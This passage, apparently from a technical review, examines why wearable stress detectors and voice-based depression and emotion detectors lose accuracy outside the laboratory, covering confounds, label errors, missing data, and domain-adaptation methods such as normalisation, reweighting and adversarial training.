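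A more recent test from Google gives a less favourable picture. For Abdel-Ghaffar, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings*, 45 employees took an online version of the Trier test while wearing a Fitbit. The researchers trained a detector on these data and applied it to a week of daily life from the same 45 people and 42 others:

| | Laboratory task | Daily life |
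|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 42% | 47% |
| Specificity | 90% | 91% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% |
| Balanced accuracy expected by chance | 50% | 63% |

Balanced accuracy seems to have risen slightly outside the laboratory, but so did the score expected by chance. Because people can't say exactly when stress began, the researchers counted a whole stress event as detected if an alarm came within ten minutes of it. When they moved the alarms to random times of day, balanced accuracy was still 63%. The detector's advantage over chance shrank from 16 points in the laboratory to 6 outside it, but remained statistically significant.

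The paper's main accuracy figure for daily life is 85%. Judging by the other figures, people reported stress in about 14% of the labelled minutes, so a detector that never predicted stress would have been correct for about 86% of those minutes.

More than half of the people in the daily-life test had also supplied training data, which could have raised the score. The laboratory labels were also unusual, because the researchers marked a minute as stressful if the sensor signals looked like a stress response, whatever the person was doing. At the usual cut-off, balanced accuracy in the laboratory was 73% with these labels and 79% with the standard ones, which are based on the phases of the Trier test. The researchers rejected the version with standard labels because it seemed to have learned a general difference between phases, not the start of a stress response.

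Changing the device can reduce a detector's performance even in the laboratory. Amin, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Stress Detection Reproducibility to Consumer Wearable Sensors*, gave 35 students three stress tasks. Detectors trained on data from the Empatica E4 wristband reached an AUC of up to 0.953 on new people wearing it. A detector that the researchers had trained earlier reached 0.723 on the same device.

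### Exercise and other causes of arousal

Running for a bus raises the heart rate and makes people sweat, as stress does. *Contextual discriminant validity in wearable stress research across activity and datasets* (Chen, Tang and Zhou, 2026) compared the two effects in an existing laboratory dataset, in which 46 people played a calm and a stressful video game on an exercise bike at different cycling speeds. Fast cycling raised heart rate by 9.1 beats per minute compared with not pedalling. Players rated the stressful game as much more stressful than the calm one, but it raised heart rate by only 1.7 beats per minute more, with a confidence interval that included zero. A detector based on heart rate would have responded mainly to the pedalling.

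Heart rate variability was lower during fast cycling, as expected, but higher during the stressful game. In Google's laboratory data, it tended to fall when a stress response began. Whether it rises or falls may therefore depend on the kind of stress, so a rule learned from a mock interview could be wrong for a video game.

Chen and colleagues also trained simple detectors on skin temperature and electrodermal activity. The AUCs were only 0.51 on new people from the training datasets, so the detectors had learned nothing useful to begin with. Their AUCs of 0.47 and 0.46 on a second dataset therefore don't show a failure to transfer.

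Exercise is one of many such causes. *Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies* also lists changes of posture, speaking and sleep. Speaking is a particular problem for detectors trained on the Trier test, because the test's most stressful part requires people to talk. *Smart Devices and Multimodal Systems for Mental Health Monitoring* adds caffeine and medication, which researchers can control in the laboratory but not in daily life.

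Researchers can discard the affected data or try to correct it. Abdel-Ghaffar and colleagues discard minutes when movement suggests exercise or the sensor seems wet or loose, since washing one's hands can look like a burst of sweat. This prevents false alarms, but the detector can't detect stress during those minutes. *Accelerometer‐based heart rate adjustment for ambulatory stress research* uses motion sensors to estimate posture and activity, and adjusts the heart rate for them. The method was developed in a laboratory, and it is unclear whether it works as well in daily life, because there is no certain record there of what people were doing or how stressed they were.

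### Errors in self-reported stress

In daily life, wearers usually provide the labels. Google's participants rated their stress from 1 to 5 several times a day and estimated how long they had felt that way. The researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as stress. People may misjudge the duration, use the scale differently or feel stressed without a clear bodily response.

Labeling errors can make a good detector look bad. If 140 of 1,000 minutes are truly stressful and people mislabel a random 10% of all minutes, they will label 126 stressful minutes correctly but call 86 calm minutes stressful. A perfect detector would seem to find only 126 of the 212 minutes labeled stressful, or 59%.

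The way labels are collected can also bias results in the detector's favour. Google's app sent many of its questions when an earlier algorithm detected a possible stress response in heart signals. Another survey asked people to explain rises in their electrodermal activity. Both methods select moments when body signals had already changed, so they may miss stress that the sensors didn't register. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Wearable Sensors for Advanced Health Monitoring and Diagnosis* recommends cortisol in saliva, measured during a Trier test, as a more objective reference. That helps in the laboratory, but repeated saliva samples would be a burden in everyday life.

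### Missing recordings and people who drop out

Laboratory studies get a recording from almost everyone who attends, but home recordings are often missed because people forget, lose interest or feel too unwell. In RADAR-MDD, 461 of the 585 participants supplied enough usable speech for analysis. Those who did the reading task contributed about 16 recordings each on average, roughly half of what the schedule allowed.

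Dineley, Lavelle and colleagues (2021), in *Remote smartphone-based speech collection*, surveyed the project's British and Spanish participants to find out why they missed recordings. The 384 people invited had completed 42% of the scheduled reading tasks and 36% of the free-speech tasks. The most common reasons were not seeing the notification (36 people), low mood (33) and forgetting (19). People with more severe depression felt less comfortable with both tasks. The survey probably understates the obstacles, because the 209 people who answered it had made more recordings than those who didn't. Many also greatly overestimated how often they had done the tasks, so researchers should count recordings instead of relying on participants' estimates.

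If low mood stops people from recording, a monitoring service loses the data it most needs. The evidence on who drops out is mixed. In the Sonde Health study, 81% of the people who didn't complete the final survey had started with moderate or severe symptoms, compared with 65% of those who did, even though the company paid participants up to $160. In RADAR-MDD, severity at the start was unrelated to supplying usable speech in the British and Dutch groups. In Spain, people who supplied usable readings were more depressed than those who didn't. Severity at the start can't show whether people skip recordings during their worst weeks.

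Wearing a sensor takes less effort, but some data are still lost. In Google's daily-life data, the signal was too noisy to measure heart rate variability in 39% of minutes, and movement prevented any heart rate measurement in 10%. The Fitbit detector switches to a simpler model when a signal is missing. With only skin temperature and electrodermal activity, its sensitivity was 25%, compared with 47% for the full system.

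Published sensitivity figures usually exclude scheduled recordings that people never made. If a voice detector identified 72% of depressed people from their recordings, as in the insurer's calls, but people made only 42% of scheduled recordings, as in RADAR-MDD, it would catch about 30% of depressed episodes at the scheduled times. The share would be lower if people were less likely to record when depressed.

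## Trials of methods for reducing the loss

The most direct remedy for a distribution shift is to label recordings from the new setting and retrain the detector on them. Labels are expensive, so researchers have developed methods that need less. Each can repair only certain kinds of shift:

| Method | What it needs from the target data | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising features | Unlabelled recordings | A constant offset or change of scale |
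| Training with added noise or echo | Nothing | Interference similar to what was added |
| Importance weighting | Unlabelled recordings | Covariate shift, if the corpora overlap |
| Correcting for prevalence | The share of people with the disorder | Prior shift |
| Resetting the cut-off | Some labelled recordings | Threshold failure |
| Aligning features | Unlabelled recordings | Differences unrelated to the label |
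| Retraining | Many labelled recordings | Any of these, and concept shift |

### Normalising by speaker or corpus

Normalisation gives every speaker, or every corpus, the same average and spread on each feature. The usual formula is

z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the measured value, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all recordings from that speaker or corpus. This removes a constant effect of the microphone, but it also removes anything constant about the person. Take two people recorded once a week for four weeks:

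| | Syllables per second | After normalising by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed in weeks 3 and 4 | 4.5, 4.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Depressed in all four weeks | 3.4, 3.4, 3.6, 3.6 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |

A detector that treats negative values as a sign of depression classifies the first person correctly every week. It misses two of the second person's depressed weeks because normalisation makes a trivial variation in speed look like a recovery.

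On PRIORI's clinical calls from two models of phone, normalising by speaker raised the AUC by about 0.1 for both depression and mania. *Addressing Variability in Speech when Recognizing Emotion and Mood In-the-Wild* (Gideon, 2019) reports that every participant had at least two calls in a normal mood and two in a depressed or manic one. The test therefore excluded people who were ill throughout, for whom the method is riskiest. Each person's mean and spread for the normalisation were also calculated from all their calls, which would not be possible on a new patient's first call.

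Gideon seems to have calculated the AUC separately for each person's calls and then averaged the results. Subtracting a constant from all of one person's calls can't change how a linear detector ranks them, so much of the gain may come from cleaner training data or from rescaling the spread of each feature. The test provides little evidence about whether normalisation makes a single cut-off work for everyone, which is the main reason to use it.

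In *Cross-Cultural Depression Recognition from Vocal Biomarkers*, by Alghowinem, Goecke and colleagues, depression detectors transferred poorly between corpora despite normalisation. The researchers used interviews from Australia and the United States and German recordings of people telling stories to a computer. In each corpus, half the people had severe depression and half had little or none. The researchers normalised 84 measurements within each person's speech, summarised them with statistics such as the maximum and range, and rescaled those statistics within each corpus. Detectors trained and tested on the same corpus classified 82% to 97% of new people correctly. Detectors trained on one or two corpora and tested on the rest were 40% to 58% accurate, and guessing would be expected to give 50%.

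The first normalisation step may have removed useful information. It sets each speaker's average pitch and loudness to 0 and their variability to 1, so a voice that is quiet or monotonous throughout no longer stands out. The remaining statistics can also depend on how long someone speaks, since a longer recording is more likely to contain an extreme value.

Normalising by corpus has a different weakness because it relies on both corpora containing the same mix of people. Suppose healthy people speak at 60 dB on average and depressed people at 56 dB. In a corpus where half the people are depressed, the mean is 58 dB, so the healthy average is 2 dB above it and the depressed average is 2 dB below. If only 10% are depressed, the mean is 59.6 dB, and the healthy average is just 0.4 dB above it. A cut-off at the mean would then flag many healthy people as depressed, even though the voices and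 microphones are unchanged.

### Training with noise, or removing it

To make a detector robust to noise, researchers can add noise to its training recordings and keep the original labels. The altered recording is

y(t) = (h ∗ s)(t) + g n(t)

Here s is the clean speech, n is the noise and g sets how loud the noise is. The room response h describes the echoes, and the operation ∗ adds up delayed, weakened copies of the speech. The alternative is speech enhancement, in which another network estimates the clean speech before the detector analyses it.

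Tzeng, Busso and Lee (2025), in *Joint Learning using Mixture-of-Expert-Based Representation*, compared the two on podcast speech with four emotions. They trained with babble at 5 dB, then tested on new podcast segments with babble or with other noises that had not occurred in training. These are the macro-F1 scores at −5 dB, where the noise is about three times as powerful as the speech:

| Method | Babble | Ambient sounds (new) | Mixed everyday noise (new) |
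|---|---|---|---|
| Training on clean speech | 0.299 | 0.426 | 0.450 |
| Training on noisy speech | 0.386 | 0.472 | 0.474 |
| Enhancement first | 0.507 | 0.435 | 0.441 |
| One network for both tasks | 0.379 | 0.489 | 0.492 |

Enhancement was best for babble, which the enhancer had been trained to remove, but did almost nothing for new noises. The result on babble also depended on the enhancer, since two other enhancers scored 0.392 and 0.437. Training on noisy speech helped with all three kinds of noise. The method proposed by Tzeng and colleagues, a network trained to clean the speech and recognise the emotion at the same time, did best on new noises.

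All these gains were smaller when the noise was weaker. At 10 dB, training on noisy speech raised the score by at most 0.016. The researchers used no target recordings, and they left out echo, so the results don't show whether training with echo works. They also added the noise after the speech was recorded, so the speakers had not raised their voices to be heard over it.

Another approach is to learn features from clean speech that carry over to noisy recordings. Tiwari and colleagues trained a method only on clean speech from IEMOCAP. It learns some features specific to each emotion class and others shared between classes, then combines them. On two other acted corpora, it improved the F1 score for arousal by 8.5 points over standard features. When the researchers added noise from places such as a cafeteria or a bus to those corpora, the improvement was only 2 to 5 points. With bus noise,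 the method scored 47.7%, lower than standard features had scored on the clean recordings.

### Giving more weight to similar recordings

Importance weighting makes source recordings count for more in training if they resemble the target data. The weight of a recording with features x is

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

If one kind of recording makes up 10% of the source data and 30% of the target data, each source example of that kind gets a weight w(x) of 3. Training then minimises the weighted average of the detector's errors. Under covariate shift, where p(y|x) is the same in both settings, this average estimates the error on target data, because multiplying p_source(x) by w(x) gives p_target(x).

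Reweighting can't create examples that the source data lack. If a tenth of 275 source speakers used a phone and everyone in the target data did, the phone users get a weight of 10 and the others get 0, which leaves about 27 people to learn from. If nobody in the source data used a phone, every weight is 0 and there are no examples to learn from.

In practice, researchers can estimate the weights with a classifier that tells the two corpora apart. If the corpora are equally large and the classifier gives a recording a probability q of coming from the target data, its weight is q/(1 − q). Suppose 98 of 100 source speakers have a q of 0.01 and the other two have a q of 0.9. The 98 get a weight of about 0.01 each and the two get 9 each, so two people carry 95% of the total weight. A common measure of how much data remains is

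effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

which is about 2 here. This is a realistic problem for depression corpora, since the classifiers of Polak and colleagues identified the corpus for at least 97.5% of speakers.

Milner and colleagues mention an early trial of importance weighting for emotion recognition, in which Hassan, Damper and Niranjan (2013) compared three ways of estimating the weights on corpora of children's speech. Two such corpora may overlap far more than a clinical interview and a phone call do. Weighting can't correct concept shift, because it keeps the source labels and changes only how much each one counts.

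### Correcting probabilities and cut-offs

If only the prevalence has changed, Bayes' rule gives an exact correction. The odds of depression are p/(1 − p), where p is the detector's probability, and

new odds = old odds × [π_T / (1 − π_T)] / [π_S / (1 − π_S)]

where π_S and π_T are the shares of people with depression in the source and target data. Going from ANDROIDS, where 54% of speakers are depressed, to a population with the 31% found in E-DAIC multiplies the odds by 0.38. A probability of 0.70 then becomes 0.47, which changes the decision at a cut-off of 0.5. Leaving the probabilities alone and raising the cut-off to 0.72 would give the same decisions.

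This correction requires accurate probabilities to begin with, and a known target prevalence. It is also possible to estimate the prevalence from the share of people the detector flags:

π_T = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

But if a new microphone has raised everyone's score, this estimate is too high, and the correction makes the false alarms worse.

Resetting the cut-off on labelled target recordings doesn't require knowing why the scores moved. It can't improve the ranking, however, so the AUC limits what it can achieve. If the scores of depressed and healthy people follow bell curves of equal width, the best possible unweighted accuracy is Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC)/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Applied to some of the failed transfers in Ishikawa and Duke's audit, this gives:

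| Detector | Test corpus | AUC | Best unweighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, sound only | CMDC | 0.768 | 70% |
| CMDC | MODMA | 0.672 | 62% |
| CMDC | E-DAIC | 0.579 | 56% |

A better cut-off would stop the CMDC detector from calling everyone in E-DAIC depressed, but it would still be only slightly better than guessing.

A few labelled cases also give only a rough cut-off. If a detector correctly detects 8 of 10 depressed people, its true sensitivity at that cut-off could easily be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.95. At a prevalence of 5%, finding 10 depressed people would mean assessing about 200. Choosing the cut-off and measuring accuracy on the same few people would make the detector look more accurate than it is, so a fair test needs a second labelled group.

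### Matching averages and covariances

Covariance matching extends normalisation by also matching how features vary together. If loudness and pitch rise together in the target data but not in the source data, normalising each separately leaves that difference in place. The method transforms every source recording by

x′ = μ_T + C_T^(1/2) C_S^(−1/2) (x − μ_S)

where μ_S and μ_T are the average feature values and C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices, which hold the variance of every feature and the covariance of every pair. Multiplying by C_S^(−1/2) removes the source pattern and multiplying by C_T^(1/2) adds the target pattern. Researchers then train a detector on the transformed recordings with their original labels.

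With a single feature, covariance matching only shifts and rescales the values. In Busquet and colleagues' experiment, the loudness gap between happy and sad speech was about half as large on a clip-on microphone as on a studio one. Covariance matching could correct this if the overall spread of loudness shrank by the same factor and the mix of emotions was the same on both devices.

With many features, the estimates need a lot of data. The 88 eGeMAPS features have 3,916 different variances and covariances, far too many to estimate reliably from the 52 speakers in MODMA. Researchers can stabilise the estimates by shrinking them towards a simpler pattern, but the match is then only approximate.

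Unlabelled data cannot show that a cue has reversed. High shimmer was associated with depression at the clinic in Aachen but with health at the one in Oldenburg. Even if the average and spread of shimmer were matched between the two clinics, a detector trained in Aachen would still treat high shimmer as a sign of depression in Oldenburg.

### Adversarial training

Domain-adversarial training learns features that make it hard to tell which corpus a recording came from. The network has three parts. One turns recordings into features, another predicts the label from the features, and a third, the domain classifier, predicts the corpus. The first two parts are trained to minimise

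L_label − λ L_domain

where L_label and L_domain are the errors in predicting the label and the corpus, while the domain classifier is trained to minimise L_domain. The features therefore improve when they help to predict the label and when they make the corpus harder to identify. The constant λ sets the balance between these aims. Training needs recordings from both corpora, but labels from only one.

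Milner and colleagues applied this to their four English emotion corpora, with a λ of 0.007. The table gives the unweighted accuracy on each test corpus:

| Training data | eNTERFACE | RAVDESS | IEMOCAP | MOSEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test corpus only | 92.0 | 75.0 | 64.1 | 52.8 |
| Other three corpora | 56.0 | 52.0 | 58.0 | 48.1 |
| Other three, then the test corpus | 84.8 | 73.2 | 67.1 | 55.5 |
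| All four | 81.6 | 75.0 | 64.2 | 55.0 |
| All four, adversarial | 79.6 | 76.8 | 64.9 | 55.6 |

Adversarial training raised the average of the four scores by 0.3 points compared with combining the corpora. Adding labelled recordings from the test corpus to a detector trained on the other three raised the average by almost 17 points. The adversarial network had labelled training data from all four corpora, so this experiment doesn't show how well it would work on a corpus with no labels. The researchers also seem to have used the test scores to decide how long to train, which could account for a difference as small as 0.3 points. The most natural test speech came from YouTube videos rather than private conversation.

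The method ADDoG (Adversarial Discriminative Domain Generalization), by Gideon and colleagues, was tested on phone calls from daily life. It replaces the domain classifier with a critic, a network that gives each recording a number. The critic learns to make the average number as high as possible for target recordings and as low as possible for source recordings, within limits on its weights. The gap between the averages is an estimate of how far apart the two sets of features are. After five such updates, the researchers hold the critic fixed and train the rest of the network to minimise

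L_emotion + average critic output (target) − average critic output (source)

This design brings the two sets closer together while keeping information about emotion. Gideon and colleagues chose it because they could not get ordinary domain-adversarial training to converge.

The first test used IEMOCAP and MSP-Improv, another corpus of improvised scenes. It divided valence into three classes, so guessing would give an unweighted accuracy of 33%.

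| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary network | ADDoG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-Improv | IEMOCAP | 43.9% | 47.4% |
| IEMOCAP | MSP-Improv | 43.2% | 44.4% |

Both gains were statistically significant but small. The results also varied less between training runs, which is useful when there are no target labels for checking which run went well. ADDoG was trained on the test recordings, without their labels. A service that received new calls every day would have to retrain it or assume that it also worked on calls it had not been trained on.

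The researchers then trained on the actors' speech and tested on PRIORI's phone calls, most of them personal. ADDoG significantly improved accuracy when the number of labelled call segments ranged from none to 800. With a few labels, using ADDoG helped about as much as doubling the number of labels. With more labels, the advantage disappeared, and with 3,200, ADDoG did significantly worse in one test than a network trained only on phone calls. An ordinary network trained on the actors' speech and the calls together did worst throughout.

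The labelled calls may be less useful than they appeared, because the researchers split the segments at random and the same 12 patients were probably in both the training and test data. This overlap doesn't affect the test without labelled calls, which is the strongest evidence that adversarial training can help on real-life recordings. That evidence covers only valence, because early experiments showed no benefit for activation.

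### Hiding the speaker

Adversarial training can also target differences between people. *Multimodal Domain Generalization for Depression Detection* (Tabaraei, Simonetta and Ntalampiras, 2026) treats each speaker in the ANDROIDS interviews as a separate domain. Its network analyses the sound and transcript of 30-second segments, and adversarial training penalises features that reveal who is speaking. Each person's result is based on their average score over all segments.

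Accuracy on new speakers rose from 90.7% to 93.2%, which means about three more of the 116 people were classified correctly. The difference was not statistically significant, which Tabaraei and colleagues attribute to having only about 23 test speakers in each round. Combining the rounds would not have made it significant, because even if the adversarial version corrected three errors and made no new ones, a difference at least that large would occur by chance a quarter of the time.

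The 93.2% may also be slightly too high, since the researchers chose the features and segment length from 36 combinations, apparently by test score. They used no target data or second corpus, so the result doesn't show that hiding the speaker helps in another clinic or in daily life. In an earlier test on DAIC-WOZ, adversarial training removed only a small part of the advantage a detector gained from having the test speakers in its training data.

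### When removing the source removes the label

*Is It PTSD or the Production?* found that adversarial training, with the source of each video as the domain, had almost no effect on a face model's performance on PTSD in the Wild. Without adversarial training, the AUC was 0.881 on new sources and 0.706 on the metadata-balanced subset, where file metadata no longer predicted the label. Adversarial training changed these values by at most 0.006 and 0.014, respectively. The model was trained without target data, and the test videos came from other sources in the same online collection, not from daily life.

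The likely reason is that 11 of the 13 sources contain only one label. Take the simplest case, in which source A has only PTSD videos and source B has only controls. Predicting the source is then the same task as predicting the label, so L_domain equals L_label once both classifiers are fully trained. The training objective becomes

L_label − λ L_label = (1 − λ) L_label

If λ is below 1, the network still minimises the same error, and the shortcut stays. If λ is above 1, the error term changes sign and the network is trained to make the label unpredictable. No value of λ removes the background while keeping the signs of PTSD.

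The method could work if each source contained equal numbers of PTSD and control videos. Furniture and lighting would then identify the source but not the label, so the network could discard them without losing accuracy.

With several sources per label, adversarial training can still remove differences between sources that share a label. Those differences are large in this corpus, where classifiers distinguished the two series of veterans' testimonials with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99. But any difference that separates all the testimonials from all the magazine interviews also predicts the label, so the training leaves it in place. In ANDROIDS, each speaker also has only one label. But the difference between the depressed speakers as a group and the others may well be depression, so hiding individual identity makes more sense there.

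Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) tries to prevent a detector from doing well on average while failing on one group. It chooses the detector θ that minimises the error of the worst group:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

Here L_g is the average error on group g. Group DRO helps if a shortcut fails for some group in the training data, such as control videos filmed in the style of the testimonials. On PTSD in the Wild, a detector that recognises production style classifies nearly every source correctly, so no group has a high error to reduce. In the same tests, group DRO also changed the AUC by at most 0.006 and 0.014.

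Disappointing results like these are common outside affective computing too. *Is It PTSD or the Production?* cites Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) as finding that methods such as adversarial training and group DRO rarely beat ordinary training under real distribution shifts. It also calls for clinically labelled recordings in which people with and without PTSD appear in every source and discuss the same range of topics.

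### More corpora and larger models

Training on several corpora exposes a detector to more voices, rooms and devices. It works best when one of those corpora resembles the target data. Alghowinem and colleagues combined their three depression corpora and tested a detector on each person after training it on everyone else. The detector was right for 75% of people. They take this as evidence that it generalises across languages and recording conditions, but the training data always included other people from the test person's corpus.

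Separate detectors for each corpus did better, and together were right for 112 of the 130 people, compared with 97 for the combined detector. Combining the corpora reduced accuracy on familiar settings. It may have helped a little on unfamiliar ones, where detectors trained on two corpora scored 50% to 58% and those trained on one scored 40% to 52%. Those tests used different groups of people, so the comparison is only approximate.

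The results for emotion are also mixed. Milner and colleagues compared detectors trained on all four corpora with detectors trained only on the test corpus. The averages were 64.7% and 64.0% respectively, leaving out the results on eNTERFACE, whose fixed sentences inflate its in-corpus score. When Gideon and colleagues tested on phone calls, adding IEMOCAP to MSP-Improv in training did not improve an ordinary network. It did improve a version of ADDoG that treats each corpus separately, provided that some of the phone calls were labelled.

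Large pretrained speech models offer another way to use varied recordings, since their developers can train them on thousands of hours of speech without emotion labels. Tzeng and colleagues added the same kind of emotion classifier to three such models, trained it on clean podcasts and tested it with babble:

| Pretrained model | Macro-F1 at −5 dB | Macro-F1 at 10 dB |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 0.136 | 0.422 |
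| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.233 | 0.502 |
| WavLM | 0.287 | 0.555 |

WavLM's pretraining included noisy and overlapping speech, which Tzeng and colleagues suggest made the model more robust. Even so, its score at −5 dB was about half its score at 10 dB, so pretraining did not remove the need for noisy examples of emotional speech.

Larger or more general models can be less accurate. Tabaraei and colleagues compared depression detectors on 30-second segments, and one that used a plain spectrogram and an Italian language model was 90.4% accurate. Replacing the spectrogram with wav2vec 2.0 lowered accuracy to 86.2%, and replacing the Italian model with a large multilingual one lowered it to 67.9%. The researchers did not adapt any of the pretrained models to depression, which may have put the larger ones at a disadvantage. All the tests were on Italian speakers from one corpus, so they don't show which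 model would transfer best.

Labeling a modest amount of target data can help more than adding another corpus. Gideon and colleagues cite a study by Abdelwahab and Busso in which labeling 9% of the target data significantly improved cross-corpus emotion recognition.

### Adapting to one person

A detector that follows the same person for months can look for changes from that person's usual state. One way is to estimate

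score now = usual score + predicted change

The person's usual score comes from earlier questionnaires or clinical ratings. The detector compares the new recording with the person's earlier ones to predict how much the score has changed. This can correct for naturally slow speech or an unusual phone, as long as the person keeps using the same phone in the same kind of situation.

Most of the accuracy may come from the earlier scores. In the app study by Hidalgo Julia and colleagues, which used participants' own phones, adding the recordings to a person's average PHQ-8 score improved the predictions only slightly.

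The PRIORI researchers used a running average of each person's ratings as the baseline, rather than a fixed one. Gideon checked this against clinicians' judgements of when treatment needed to change, and found that comparing everyone with the same population average raised many false alarms.

A running average can also come to treat a long illness as normal. In one of Gideon's examples, the half-life is 16 ratings, so a rating made 16 weeks ago counts half as much as a new one. If someone with a long history of weekly ratings has been depressed for the past 26 weeks, those weeks account for

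1 − 2^(−26/16) = 68%

of the weight in the average. The detector would then compare the person's current mood mostly with the same depressive episode. A longer half-life slows this down, but also makes the average slower to adjust when someone's health changes for good.

Researchers could instead set a fixed baseline from weeks when a clinician judged the person to be well. Recordings from a long depression would still differ from that baseline, but many patients first seek help when they are already ill and have no earlier recordings.
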